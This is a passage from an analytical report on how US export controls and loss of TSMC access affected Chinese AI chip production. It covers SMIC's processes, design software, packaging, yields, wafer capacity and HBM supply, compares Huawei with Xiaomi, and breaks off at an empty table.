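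Interfaces to off-chip memory are harder to assess. The Kirin 9030 Pro works with Samsung LPDDR5X phone memory rated at 9,600 megatransfers a second, and some phones with the chip use memory from the Chinese maker CXMT. A modern memory interface therefore exists on N+3, although the processor may not run the memory at its full rated speed.

Evidence on the HBM interface, which matters far more for AI, is much weaker. A version for SMIC's process must exist if SMIC made working Ascend 910Bs, as the dates suggest. But TSMC made the compute dies in the samples that outsiders opened, so any interface on those dies is a version for TSMC's process. The same doubt applies to the fast transceivers that link Ascend processors in a CloudMatrix system.

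The smaller designers have published even less. In the November 2026 statement that Yicai Global reported, Biren did not say which of its replacements were circuit blocks or who supplied them.

A vendor that ports a design block to a process has to recover the cost from that process's customers, and SMIC's most advanced processes have few. SMIC's licensing of N+2 and N+3 to HLMC could help, because one set of blocks might then serve both foundries. Ahmad and Wagner say Cambricon and Alibaba's chip division, T-Head, could benefit as SMIC's and Huawei's advances spread to other Chinese firms.

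### Design software

Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens together hold more than 70% of China's market for chip-design software, according to MLex's *US lifts China export curbs on Synopsys, Siemens, Cadence software* (2025). Three US measures affected that market.

The first restriction on design software came with the 2020 US action against Huawei. HiSilicon could keep using the tools it already had, but CSIS reports that US suppliers have since been barred from renewing its licences or sending it updates. An old copy becomes less useful over time because the software has to work with each foundry's process design kit. SMIC's N+3 process introduced quadruple-patterned wires and new ways for a transistor's surroundings to change its behaviour, and a 2020 version may not handle all of these well.

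Huawei announced in March 2023 that it had developed its own design tools for 14nm chips. CSIS notes that nobody outside the company had verified the claim, and doubts that Huawei could have completed 7nm tools in time for a phone launched that summer. Industry officials told CSIS that Huawei had most likely designed the phone's chip, the Kirin 9000S, with pirated American software.

Ahmad and Wagner instead take the Kirin 9000S, 9010 and 9020 as clear proof that Huawei already had Chinese tools and a working design flow. Their argument assumes that Huawei had no access to Western tools, which CSIS's sources doubted, and no one can tell from a finished chip which program placed its cells. The officials, however, were anonymous and gave only a judgement of likelihood. Huawei may well have used its own software for some steps and old or unlicensed copies of Western tools for others. After three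 years and several chips without legal updates, a design flow based entirely on pirated tools looks less likely than it did in 2023.

The second measure applied to all of China but covered software for future chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Certain 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions on Four Section 1758 Technologies* (2022) set a licence requirement, effective 14 October 2022, for software specially designed for chips with gate-all-around transistors. Foundries need these transistors, in which the gate completely surrounds the channel, at about 3nm and below. The control covers tools that turn RTL code into a finished layout and tools that optimise power or timing.

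BIS conceded that the line was hard to draw because vendors sell their software in modules not sorted by chip type, and it asked the industry which features mattered. SMIC's 7nm-class processes use fin transistors, so the control did not affect any of the redesigns described so far. It would affect Chinese designers only once a Chinese foundry offered a gate-all-around process.

The third measure was much broader and lasted 40 days. On 23 May 2025 BIS told Cadence that it needed a licence to supply a wide class of design software and technology if any party to the deal was in China or was a Chinese "military end user" anywhere, according to a company filing quoted by TipRanks. Siemens received a letter dated the same day. Synopsys received its letter on 29 May and suspended its financial guidance (Synopsys, 2025).

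BIS withdrew the restrictions on 2 July. Bloomberg Law's *Chip Design Software Makers Win US Reprieve in China Trade Deal* (2025) describes this as part of a US-China trade deal, which Ahmad and Wagner connect to rare earths. Synopsys said it was working to restore access to the restricted products in China. *A statement from Tony Hemmelgarn* (2025) reports that Siemens had already restored full access and resumed sales and support. Chinese customers had therefore lost access to products they already had, as well as the chance to buy more. Even designers on good terms with Washington now had a reason to pay for Chinese tools in case access was cut off again.

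The July reversal did not help Huawei, which remained on the Entity List. Cambricon, Biren and Moore Threads should be in the same position, although until September 2025 unlisted companies in the same groups could arguably still buy the software. In July 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) also announced a penalty against Cadence, partly for the later transfer within China of software and design technology that Cadence had exported to a Chinese customer, CSCC.

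Chinese substitutes exist, but it is hard to tell how complete they are. Researchers at Peking University have announced a prototype tool for LogicFolding, Huawei's die-stacking method, but Ahmad and Wagner caution that the prototype is far from replacing everything Synopsys or Cadence sells. Better evidence of completeness would be an advanced chip that a company other than Huawei designed using only Chinese tools, including for the final checks.

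### Packaging

Chinese designers also lost TSMC's CoWoS packaging, which was easier to replace than the dies. According to Patel and colleagues, export rules in 2023 did not restrict any of the equipment for this kind of packaging.

The Ascend processors are good evidence on this point but poor evidence about SMIC's dies, because TSMC made most of their compute dies. TSMC almost certainly did not assemble those dies into Huawei's packages. Huawei shipped an estimated total of more than a million Ascends in 2024 and 2025, so someone other than TSMC was packaging such chips in volume. The share that failed during assembly is unknown. The Kirin 9030 is not evidence on this point, because its package has no silicon base and stacks the memory above the processor, as is common in phones.

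LogicFolding needs hybrid bonding, a more demanding technique that fuses the metal contacts of two pieces of silicon without solder. Factories can bond single dies onto a wafer, or bond two whole wafers and then cut them up. B.W. Yang, a professor at Taiwan's National Tsing Hua University quoted by TechSoda, says that the United States, the Netherlands and Japan strictly control the machines for bonding single dies. Machines for bonding whole wafers, a speciality of the Austrian company EV Group, are easier to get. He adds that the Chinese equipment makers Naura and Piotech can supply tools for the 1.5-micrometre contact spacing that LogicFolding needs.

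Bonding whole wafers pairs some good dies with bad ones. A factory that places single dies can avoid this by testing them first and discarding the bad ones. If 70% of the dies on each wafer work, only about 49% of the pairs will, unless the designer builds in spare circuits.

Huawei's own figures suggest that stacking also makes SMIC process more wafer area for each processor, even though the chip takes up less space in the phone. Huawei measured the stacked Kirin 2026 at 62.5% of the core die area of the Kirin 9030 Pro, so if the chip has two layers of equal size, together they use 125% of the earlier chip's silicon. Huawei also measured the same performance at 0.9 volts instead of 1.1. The lower voltage alone would cut switching energy by about a third, so the claimed efficiency gain is believable.

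Huawei plans to shrink the contact spacing to 720nm within three years and make more than 200 million vertical connections, according to TrendForce (2026). At that spacing, 200 million contacts would cover about 104 square millimetres, nearly the area of a Kirin 9000S. TrendForce also cites a Chinese newspaper, STAR Market Daily, which expects three to five more years of work on contact spacing, warped wafers, alignment and the design software.

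## How many AI chips can be made at SMIC?

Huawei and the other designers now depend on how many working dies SMIC can produce and how much HBM they can obtain to package with them. Neither SMIC nor Huawei publishes these numbers, so nearly all the figures come from research firms and anonymous sources. Estimates for the same year differ by a factor of four, and simple arithmetic helps to judge which estimates are believable.

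### Why large dies are harder to make

Defects, such as stray particles or badly printed wires, land on a wafer more or less at random. If a wafer has on average D defects per square centimetre, a die of area A has on average A × D of them, and the chance that it has none is:

yield = exp(−A × D)

Fewer large dies than small ones fit on a wafer, and a smaller share of them work. The number of dies of area A that fit on a wafer of diameter d is roughly πd²/4A − πd/√(2A), where the second term accounts for loss around the edge. The table applies both formulas to a standard 300mm wafer. The phone die's area comes from a teardown, and the two Ascend areas are the Epoch AI estimates mentioned earlier. The defect densities are illustrative, because SMIC does not publish its own.

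| Die | Area | Dies per wafer | Yield at 0.1 defects per cm² | Good dies | Yield at 0.3 defects per cm² | Good dies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirin 9000S | 107 mm² | 596 | 90% | 536 | 73% | 432 |
| Ascend 950 (one of two) | 400 mm² | 143 | 67% | 96 | 30% | 43 |
| Ascend 910C (one of two) | 665 mm² | 80 | 51% | 41 | 14% | 11 |

Tripling the defect density reduces SMIC's output of good phone dies by about a fifth, but its output of good 910C dies by almost three quarters. A process can therefore be good enough for phone chips and still yield far too few working AI processors.

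The table also shows that Huawei can make more packages from each wafer with the smaller dies in the Ascend 950. At 0.3 defects per square centimetre, a wafer provides enough dies for about five 910Cs or 21 Ascend 950s, though each Ascend 950 package contains 40% less silicon than a 910C.

Epoch AI gives an example that assumes a 70% yield for a Kirin phone die of 137 square millimetres. That implies about 0.26 defects per square centimetre, and a yield of only 12% for a die of 800 square millimetres. Real chips do somewhat better than the formula, because a designer can switch off a faulty core and sell the rest of the die.

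### Reported yields for Ascend dies

Press reports of actual yields conflict. In November 2024, Trivium China's *Huawei plans to push Ascend 910C into mass production in 2025* (2024) cited a Reuters report that the 910C's yield was about 20%, and gave a reported 50% for the 910B. Three months later, the Financial Times put the 910C's yield at nearly 40%, according to Tsai and Li's *Huawei Ascend 910C reportedly hits 40% yield, turns profitable*. TrendForce's *China Advances in AI Chips* (2025), citing the same report, says the yield was 20% a year earlier and the target is 60%, which it calls standard for similar chips. In August 2026, Tom's Hardware's *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (2026) cited the Financial Times for yields of less than a third on SMIC's most advanced processes, without saying when its sources gave that figure.

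| Date | Product | Yield | Original report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | Huawei's AI chips | 20% | Financial Times |
| November 2024 | Ascend 910C | about 20% | Reuters |
| November 2024 | Ascend 910B | about 50% | not named |
| February 2025 | Ascend 910C | nearly 40% | Financial Times |
| August 2026 or earlier | SMIC's "5nm" and 7nm processes | under a third | Financial Times |

These sources may have measured different things. In *Huawei reportedly facing bad AI chip yields*, Shilov discusses a claim that four out of five 910B dies were defective. Some readers took this to mean that Huawei had to throw those dies away, while others thought it could still sell them with some cores disabled or at lower clock speeds. Shilov doubted the first reading, since a true yield of 20% would make the chip too expensive to produce.

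The 910C and the 910B probably use the same compute die, so a large difference between their yields is odd. The difference would make sense if the 910C figure counted finished pairs of dies, because if half of the dies work and they are paired without testing, both dies work in only 25% of pairs. But a packaging company would normally test the dies first. TSMC also made many of the dies in both products, so a yield for the 910C may not reflect SMIC's process.

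By this formula, a 20% yield on a 665-square-millimetre die implies 0.24 defects per square centimetre, and a 40% yield implies 0.14. At either density, more than three quarters of Kirin 9000S dies would work. SMIC's ability to supply Huawei's phones therefore doesn't rule out even the lowest reported Ascend yields.

SMIC's reported problems also go beyond stray defects. *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024) mentions rumours of poor parametric yield, meaning that some chips work but miss their targets for speed or power. *China's chip advances stall as U.S. curbs hit Huawei AI Product* (Gao and Wu, 2024) quotes a source who blamed Chinese equipment used alongside ASML's scanners. On at least one trial line, engineers had to replace the Chinese equipment with foreign machines to get reasonable output.

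### How many wafers SMIC can process

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues estimated that SMIC could process 45,000 wafers a month at 7nm and below by the end of that year, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. They called this estimate conservative. SMIC shipped 2.9 million 8-inch-equivalent wafers in the second quarter of 2026, which is equivalent to about 430,000 wafers a month at the larger 300mm size. The 60,000 estimated for 2026 would be about a seventh of that.

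Patel and colleagues also wrote that 20,000 wafers a month would be enough for millions of Ascend dies a month. That can't be right for dies of 665 square millimetres, because 20,000 wafers hold only 1.6 million, even if every die works. The claim would be right per year, since 20,000 wafers a month at a 40% yield would give about 7.7 million dies a year, enough for more than 3 million 910Cs.

Huawei probably needs far fewer wafers than that. Epoch AI's median estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million Ascends: 430,000 910Cs and 1.07 million 950-generation processors. If SMIC made every die and a fifth of the packages failed, Huawei would need roughly 5,500 to 9,700 wafers a month at the defect densities calculated above. That is 9% to 16% of the capacity Patel and colleagues expect.

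The bank JP Morgan estimated that Huawei would get 600,000 to 650,000 large dies from Chinese factories in 2025 and 800,000 to 850,000 in 2026, counting each as 700 square millimetres, according to 3DTested's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs*. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to make about 2.5 million dies in 2025, enough for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs. That is about four times JP Morgan's estimate for the same year.

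SMIC is also slow. JP Morgan estimates that turning a blank wafer into a packaged Ascend takes about eight months, compared with about three months for similar processes at TSMC, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. The long cycle delays the benefit of any improvement, though it doesn't by itself lower a factory's monthly output. An Ascend packaged in December 2026 started as a wafer around April.

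### How many Ascends Huawei makes

Some estimates of Huawei's output count processors, while others count dies. Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* (2025) reports that, according to Bloomberg's sources in September 2025, Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, roughly double the 2025 number, and up to 1.6 million Ascend dies in total. Asia Business Daily's *Huawei to Double Advanced AI Chip Production Next Year* adds that the same sources expected up to 1 million dies in 2025. The lowest estimate for 2025 is a US official's figure of about 200,000 chips, which Patel and colleagues called "significantly off the mark".

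| Source | Date | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial Times, via Tsai and Li | February 2025 | – | 400,000 (plan) | – |
| US official | 2025 | – | about 200,000 | – |
| Patel and colleagues | September 2025 | 507,000 | 805,000 | 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs with Chinese HBM alone |
| Bloomberg, via Gulf News and Asia Business Daily | September 2025 | – | about 300,000 910Cs; up to 1 million dies | 600,000 910Cs; up to 1.6 million dies |
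| JP Morgan, via 3DTested | – | – | 600,000 to 650,000 Chinese-made dies | 800,000 to 850,000 Chinese-made dies |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | – | 800,000 | 1.5 million |

The forecasts disagree less when both are counted in dies. Bloomberg's 300,000 910Cs would use 600,000 of its million dies, leaving 400,000 for single-die 910Bs, for a total of up to 700,000 processors. Patel and colleagues forecast 805,000, which is not much higher. The main difference is that they expected 653,000 of the processors to be 910Cs, so their total needs almost 1.5 million dies.

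The estimates also differ in which dies they count. Patel and colleagues include dies TSMC made, and Bloomberg's projections include Huawei's existing inventory. JP Morgan counts only Chinese production, which would have been enough for about 300,000 910Cs in 2025. The official's figure of 200,000 is closest to JP Morgan's, so the official may have been counting only what China could make itself. If the figure was meant to cover all the Ascends Huawei sold, it was almost certainly too low.

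Huawei's revenue supports that conclusion. *Huawei expects AI chip revenue to hit ~$12B in 2026*, a Financial Times report by Wu, puts Huawei's 2025 AI chip revenue at $7.5 billion. If Huawei sold 200,000 processors, that would be $37,500 each, close to the $40,000 that Epoch AI gives for Nvidia's far faster B300. If it sold 800,000, the price would be about $9,400. The revenue may include servers and networking, which would make the real price per chip lower and the 200,000 count slightly less implausible, but a figure in the high hundreds of thousands fits better.

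### What happened to the forecasts

The forecasts for 2025 are hard to check because Huawei has not published its shipments. Epoch AI's later estimate of 800,000 agrees with the forecast by Patel and colleagues, but Epoch AI takes several of its inputs from their firm, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The plan the Financial Times reported in February 2025, for 100,000 910Cs and 300,000 910Bs, was probably too low.

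Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to make fewer Ascends in 2026 than in 2025 unless it could smuggle in memory. They thought Chinese memory could support 300,000 in twelve months, but IDC counted 572,000 Huawei processors in the first half of the year alone. Although that count may include small chips that need no HBM, and some of the processors may have been made in 2025, the expected fall didn't happen.

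Patel and colleagues considered whether Huawei might switch to slower memory but thought it unsuitable for leading language models. Huawei seems to have switched anyway. It designed the Ascend 950PR for prefill, which depends less on memory bandwidth than decode. RTHK (2026) reported in March that Huawei planned to ship about 750,000 of the chips in 2026, with full shipments starting in the second half of the year.

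To reach Epoch AI's figure of 1.5 million, Huawei would need about 930,000 processors in the second half, 60% more than IDC counted in the first. That is possible if the 950PR arrived on schedule. The total would make Huawei's output look better than it is, because the 950PR has half the memory bandwidth of the 910C. Epoch AI calculates that the 1.5 million processors together would have the arithmetic capacity of about 880,000 Nvidia H100s.

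### Phones and rival designers

SMIC makes the Kirin processors in Huawei's phones with the same processes as Huawei's Ascend AI chips. Gao and Wu reported in 2024 that Huawei needed tens of millions of Kirin processors a year, compared with hundreds of thousands of Ascends. By October 2026, Huawei had shipped more than 100 million devices with Kirin chips since August 2023, or about 32 million a year, according to Global Times' *Huawei's Kirin 9050 series has been mass-produced* (2026). If each chip had a 140-square-millimetre die like the Kirin 9030's, they would need 7,000 to 8,500 wafers a month at the defect densities used above, about as many as the Ascends need.

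Patel and colleagues point out that small dies make better business sense for SMIC at its current yields. The wafers for 10 million phone chips could instead provide 500,000 to 870,000 910C dies, but many more would end up as scrap.

Patel and colleagues argued in 2025 that Huawei could cut phone production to free wafers for AI chips, because Oppo and Xiaomi could still order phone processors from TSMC and keep the Chinese market supplied. The November 2026 rule weakens that argument, because a Chinese phone designer that can't get a licence may either buy processors from Qualcomm or MediaTek or order them from SMIC, which would add to demand for SMIC's wafers.

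Chinese designers were already competing for SMIC's 7nm capacity, which Liang and Li's *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (2026) described in July as a more immediate constraint than the designers' own abilities. Cambricon is the best example. Goldman Sachs expected it to make 142,000 AI chips in 2025, and Bloomberg's sources said it was aiming for half a million in 2026, according to 3DTested's *Chinese tech firm Cambricon looks to step into Nvidia void* (2025). Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026* noted that SMIC would have to take wafers from other important customers to meet that target. IDC's figures imply that Cambricon shipped only about 100,000 chips in the first half of 2026, so it is probably well behind. SMIC's limited capacity could explain this, but so could a shortage of memory.

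By the arithmetic above, Huawei's phones and Ascends together need 13,000 to 18,000 wafers a month, less than a third of the 60,000 that Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to have in 2026. If more than two thirds of that capacity were free, fifteen designers should not have to compete for it. Either SMIC's usable capacity is smaller than Patel and colleagues expected, its yields are worse than the press reports suggest, or other customers use much of the capacity. JP Morgan's lower estimate of die output fits the first two explanations.

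### SMIC's prices and utilisation

SMIC's published results show that it is short of capacity, but mostly for older chips. Tom's Hardware reports that SMIC used 93.7% of its capacity in the second quarter of 2026, up from 68.1% in the first quarter of 2023. Its average selling price rose 5.7% in three months. SMIC had already raised prices by about 10% in December 2025, and co-chief executive Zhao Haijun announced another increase for the third quarter.

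SMIC's revenue reached $3.01 billion in the second quarter and a record $3.19 billion in the third. *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026) puts the Chinese share of third-quarter sales at 90.8%. Ma gives no utilisation rate for the quarter but quotes an industry analyst who describes utilisation as close to full. Zhao expects a severe capacity shortage in 2027 that lasts until the middle or second half of 2028.

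These figures give little information about the 7nm lines. Zhao told analysts that the extra demand in the second quarter was mostly for power-management chips, optical components and other parts used alongside AI processors. He also argued for higher prices, saying SMIC's wafers were still much cheaper than those of the industry's leaders.

At 7nm, SMIC seems to charge more than TSMC. The Financial Times' sources put the difference at 40% to 50%. At those prices, if SMIC's yield is a third and a comparable foundry's is 60%, each working die from SMIC costs 2.5 to 2.7 times as much. Huawei can pay that because its customers have few alternatives. The Financial Times reported that the Ascend line became profitable when its yield reached 40%.

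### Other factories

Since about 2022, Huawei has been working around SMIC's limits by building up a network of factories linked to it. Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala estimated that the network would spend $7.3 billion on foreign chipmaking equipment in 2024, which would make it the fourth-largest buyer in the world. More than half of the equipment came from American companies. They also reported that the network puts companies that are not on the US Entity List next to companies that are. Pengjin, which was not listed, was building a plant across the street from PXW, a listed maker of advanced chips, and could import nearly all the machines that PXW could not.

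In September 2025, all of Huawei's high-volume production was still at SMIC, according to Patel and colleagues, although they cited reports that Huawei's own plants could overtake SMIC in 2026. Tom's Hardware still said in 2026 that this could happen once the plants were fully operational. No one has published a teardown of a chip from any of Huawei's plants.

Hua Hong, China's second-largest foundry group, has a more definite plan. CNews' *Китайский гигант микроэлектроники запускает выпуск ИИ-чипов на новом техпроцессе* relays a March 2026 Reuters report that Hua Hong's subsidiary Huali, also known as HLMC, was preparing a 7nm process at its Fab 6 in Shanghai. Three sources said Huawei was helping. This is consistent with SMIC having reportedly licensed its processes to Huali.

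Huali aimed to process a few thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026. Three thousand a month would be 36,000 a year, about as many as Sophgo is thought to have ordered from TSMC. At yields of 20% to 40%, those wafers would provide 580,000 to 1.2 million 910C dies, though yields on a new line would probably start lower. Any chips from the line will arrive too late to matter in 2026.

### The memory shortage

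No Chinese company was making HBM in volume when the December 2024 rule restricted foreign supply, but Chinese buyers had stockpiled it. Patel and colleagues estimate that these buyers had obtained 13 million stacks, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs at eight stacks each. Samsung supplied 11.4 million of the stacks, including 7 million in the month between the rule's announcement and its enforcement.

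Epoch AI works out how much of this was left at the start of 2026:

1. Thirteen million stacks of 16 gigabytes hold 208 million gigabytes, and Epoch AI assumes that 80% of that, about 166 million, went to Huawei.
2. By the end of 2025, Huawei had made about 300,000 910Bs with 64 gigabytes each and 610,000 910Cs with 128 gigabytes each. Allowing for a fifth of the packages failing, these used about 122 million gigabytes.
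3. The remaining 45 million gigabytes would support about 280,000 more 910Cs after the same losses.

Epoch AI's total of 430,000 910Cs for 2026 includes 150,000 that would use memory smuggled in during 2025. It estimated the amount smuggled from unusually high revenue at two distributors of Samsung chips, and calls the result highly speculative. Patel and colleagues believed that this particular route had closed after they exposed it.

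Chinese memory makers can't yet fill the gap. Patel and colleagues expected CXMT, the largest of them, to produce about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. Epoch AI's estimate is similar, at 240,000 Ascend 950DTs, the version of the 950 designed for high memory bandwidth.

Both may be too high. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* reported in November 2026 that no Chinese manufacturer could make HBM in volume. CXMT had sent samples of HBM3E, a recent generation of HBM, to several Chinese designers and planned limited production by the end of the year. Its yield was 20% to 30%, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix. A smaller company, XMC, which Epoch AI also counts as a supplier, had been building an HBM line since early 2024 but had no confirmed output.

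Huawei says it designs its own HBM but does not name the manufacturer. Tom's Hardware says the card built on Huawei's 950PR chip has 112 gigabytes of HBM, while Epoch AI thinks the memory is closer to the LPDDR used in phones, which CXMT makes in large quantities. Epoch AI cites the chip's low bandwidth and a purported photograph in which the memory sits too far from the compute dies for HBM. If Epoch AI is right, half of Huawei's planned 2026 output doesn't depend on HBM.

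### Which limit binds in late 2026

HBM is the tightest limit on production of the processors that need fast memory. The stockpile is nearly gone by Epoch AI's estimate, CXMT has barely started making it, and the 950DT was due only in the fourth quarter. The Chinese government's requests in 2025 also suggest that HBM is the main constraint. According to Patel and colleagues, it asked Washington during trade talks to relax the controls on HBM but did not ask for access to TSMC or to lithography machines.

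SMIC's wafers are the more likely limit for the 950PR and for some of the smaller designers' chips. If Huawei had plenty of wafers and could use ordinary memory, it could respond to a shortage of HBM by making many more 950PRs than the 750,000 it planned. According to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei*, Eric Xu, a Huawei chairman, said in the autumn of 2026 that the company lacked the production capacity to meet demand even in China, so weak demand doesn't explain the modest plan. But Xu did not specify which kind of capacity was short, and the obstacle could instead be packaging or the current high price of ordinary memory.

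JP Morgan's figures strengthen the case for wafers. Its 800,000 to 850,000 Chinese-made dies contain enough silicon for 700,000 to 740,000 950-generation processors, about two thirds of the 1.07 million that Epoch AI estimates. With the capacity that Patel and colleagues assume, SMIC could make that many several times over. Figures for SMIC's monthly 7nm output would settle this, unlike a teardown of a large sample of 950PRs, but SMIC doesn't release them.

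The November rule will probably shift the balance further towards wafers, but not immediately. If JP Morgan's eight-month figure applies, a designer who placed an order on 19 November with a finished SMIC layout would receive packaged chips around July 2027. Most of the affected designers would have to redo their layouts first.

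## Did denying foundry access achieve what the export controls were meant to achieve?

US officials never set a measurable target for the foundry rules, and the aims they described ranged from narrow to broad. The narrowest was to stop TSMC from making Huawei's chips with American technology. The broadest was that of the October 2022 equipment rules, which CSIS describes as an attempt to push Chinese chipmaking back to a level less advanced than 14nm by cutting factories off from machines, spare parts, maintenance and expert advice. That aim has failed, because SMIC's N+2 and N+3 chips, both more advanced than 14nm, have gone on sale since then.

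Most of the argument is about something in between, namely whether Chinese AI developers ended up with less computing power than they would have had if TSMC had kept its Chinese customers. Five tests help to break that down:

- Quality: how much work one processor does.
- Volume: how many processors Chinese designers can get in a year.
- Delay: how many years later a given process or chip arrives.
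- Cost: what buyers pay for the same amount of computing.
- Use: which AI models Chinese developers can train, and how widely they can run them.

The right comparison in each case is with the same designer if it still had access to TSMC. Press reports usually compare Huawei with Nvidia, which attributes to the ban a gap that partly existed before it. The tests are also not equally important. Higher costs hurt Huawei, but the US government gains little if Chinese buyers pay more and still get their chips. The test of use comes closest to the rules' purpose since 2022, though foundry access is only one of several things that affect use.

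### What Xiaomi could order from TSMC

Xiaomi, the world's third-largest phone maker, shows what a Chinese chip designer could get while it still had access to TSMC. BIS has not put the company on the Entity List. Xiaomi restarted work on large chips in 2021, a year after Huawei lost TSMC, and released the first phone processor from that effort, the Xring O1, in May 2025 and the Xring O3 in August 2026. The Indian Express' *Xiaomi launches new Xring chip, partners with TSMC for production* cites two people familiar with the matter as saying TSMC would make the O3 on its 3nm process. Xiaomi and TSMC did not comment.

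| | Xiaomi | Huawei |
|---|---|---|
| Staff of the chip design unit | more than 3,000 in 2026 | about 7,000 in 2020 |
| Phone processor | Xring O3, August 2026 | Kirin 9030, 2025 |
| Foundry and process | TSMC, 3nm | SMIC, N+3 (7nm-class) |
| Speed | 25% above Qualcomm's Snapdragon 8 Elite Gen 5, according to Xiaomi | about level with Android flagships three years older |
| Devices sold with its own processors | about 1 million with the O1 | more than 100 million since August 2023 |

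HiSilicon had more than twice as many people in 2020 as Xiaomi's chip unit has now, and it was among TSMC's first customers for N5. Without the ban, it would almost certainly have reached 3nm no later than Xiaomi did. Instead, in 2025 it was using a process less dense than the N5 process it had used in 2020. The ban has set Huawei's phone chips back by more than five years, and SMIC still hasn't matched N5.

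The gap in speed is harder to measure because Xiaomi's figures are launch claims. ETV Bharat's *Xiaomi Unveils In-House 'Xring O3' SoC Built On TSMC's 3nm Process* (2026) reports that Xiaomi also claims the O3's processor cores use about a quarter less power than Qualcomm's. Even if Xiaomi's chip has no real lead over Qualcomm's, it is level with current flagships, while Huawei's is about three years behind them.

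Xiaomi's experience also shows that part of Huawei's expense is unrelated to SMIC. According to The Indian Express, Xiaomi has put more than 20 billion yuan into Xring chips. That is 20,000 yuan for each of the million devices that use the O1, while Xiaomi's average phone sold for 1,329 yuan in the first half of 2026. The money also paid for later chips, but a designer without Huawei's sales loses a lot of money on advanced processors even when the best foundry makes them. Xiaomi had sold only about 150,000 phones with the O1 and planned 200,000 to 300,000 with the O3, so its sales don't indicate the volumes Huawei would have reached.

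Phone chips are an imperfect stand-in for AI processors, because from October 2022 even a Chinese company in good standing with TSMC needed a licence to order a fast data-centre chip. Two other Xiaomi chips are closer to AI hardware. One source told The Indian Express that Xiaomi had contracted TSMC to make the Xring O100, a 6nm chip that runs Xiaomi's MiMo language model on consumer devices, and the Xring D100, a 3nm chip for autonomous driving. Xiaomi plans to put both into use in 2027.

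The November 2026 rule also threatens these chips. Kiến Thức's Vietnamese article *TSMC siết đơn chip Trung Quốc, Xiaomi và OPPO bị ảnh hưởng?* notes that most Xiaomi, Oppo and Vivo phones use Qualcomm or MediaTek processors, which the rule probably does not affect, and that the main risk is to the Xring line. Soha's *Mỹ áp quy định xuất khẩu mới* relays a Financial Times report that TSMC and Samsung had told some Chinese customers that deliveries would stop while the foundries applied for licences. A person in the industry expected the Commerce Department to license phone chips, but slowly. If it does not license them, Xiaomi will no longer be a useful comparison from 2027.

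The effect on Huawei's AI processors can only be estimated roughly. TSMC's N5 process holds about 138 million transistors per square millimetre, against about 100 million for a typical 7nm-class process, so an Ascend 910C of the same area made on N5 could fit almost 40% more circuits. If speed rose in proportion, the chip would reach about 1,080 teraflops instead of 780, or a little under half of Blackwell's speed instead of a third. Higher clock speeds or a 3nm process would raise that figure, while analogue circuits, which hardly shrink, would lower it. With access to TSMC, Huawei would probably still have trailed Nvidia, but by a smaller margin.

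### What else was holding China back, or helping it

Losing TSMC hurt Huawei for so long because SMIC stayed behind, largely for lack of EUV lithography machines. Industry sources told CSIS that ASML had been poised to ship EUV machines to China, and that SMIC had planned to work with European laboratories such as Imec on a process that used them. The Trump administration reportedly stopped the shipments through a separate measure, an informal agreement with the Dutch government in early 2020. Without that agreement, HiSilicon might have moved from TSMC to a Chinese EUV process, and the ban on TSMC would have disrupted Huawei for much less time.

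Memory controls came later and affect volume more than quality. Patel and colleagues calculated in September 2025 that Huawei could make about 300,000 910Cs in 2026 with Chinese HBM, but more than 5 million if it had enough memory for every advanced die SMIC could produce. HBM would then account for almost the whole shortfall. But 5 million 910Cs need 10 million dies. At the 20% to 40% yields newspapers have reported, making that many dies would take 26,000 to 52,000 wafers a month, or 43% to 87% of the 7nm capacity that Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to have. SMIC also has to make Kirin processors and other designers' chips, and its real capacity is probably smaller. HBM clearly limited output, but by much less than this calculation implies.

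The dies that Sophgo is thought to have obtained from TSMC made the controls less effective. The Ascend chips that Patel and colleagues expected for 2025 required more than twice as many dies as JP Morgan expected Chinese factories to make. If both estimates are right, more than half of the dies Huawei needed that year came from TSMC, which was not supposed to supply any. The effect of denying foundry access on production volume could not be properly tested until 2026, when that stock was running out.

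Washington also repeatedly changed its policy on which Nvidia chips could be sold to China. It banned the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, then let sales resume in 2025, which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said was necessary to restart Chinese shipments of rare earths and magnets. In May 2026 it approved about 10 Chinese companies as buyers of the faster H200, but Beijing held up the imports to protect Chinese suppliers, according to Tom's Hardware. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department's under secretary, told Congress in July that "very few" had shipped. By 19 August, Chinese officials had relented, and ByteDance and Tencent had each received around 10,000.

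Some Chinese developers got access to Nvidia processors by other routes, and many rented them in foreign data centres, mainly in South-east Asia. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the November rule requires a licence for advanced chips bound for any data centre that gives a Chinese company access to more than 12 million TPP. That is the combined rating of about 960 Ascend 910Cs, which is small for a training cluster. Nvidia processors were also smuggled, but nobody has established how many. Tom's Hardware cites sources who claim that 1.5 million were smuggled, and also mentions an alleged diversion of $7.5 billion worth. If both figures described the same chips, each would have cost $5,000 on average, far too little for a current Nvidia processor.

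### What AI developers did with Chinese chips

Chinese AI developers have run trained models on Chinese chips for some time, but training models on them is harder. In June, Feng (2026) wrote in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* that Chinese chipmakers had succeeded at running models but were struggling with training. The same month, Shen (2026) reported in *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* that a growing number of laboratories were moving earlier phases of training to Chinese hardware.

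The difference between pre-training and post-training matters for judging the claims. In pre-training, a model learns nearly all its weights from an enormous body of text. Post-training then adjusts the model to follow instructions or solve problems, and usually needs far less computing.

| Model | Developer | Size in parameters | Chips | What the chips did |
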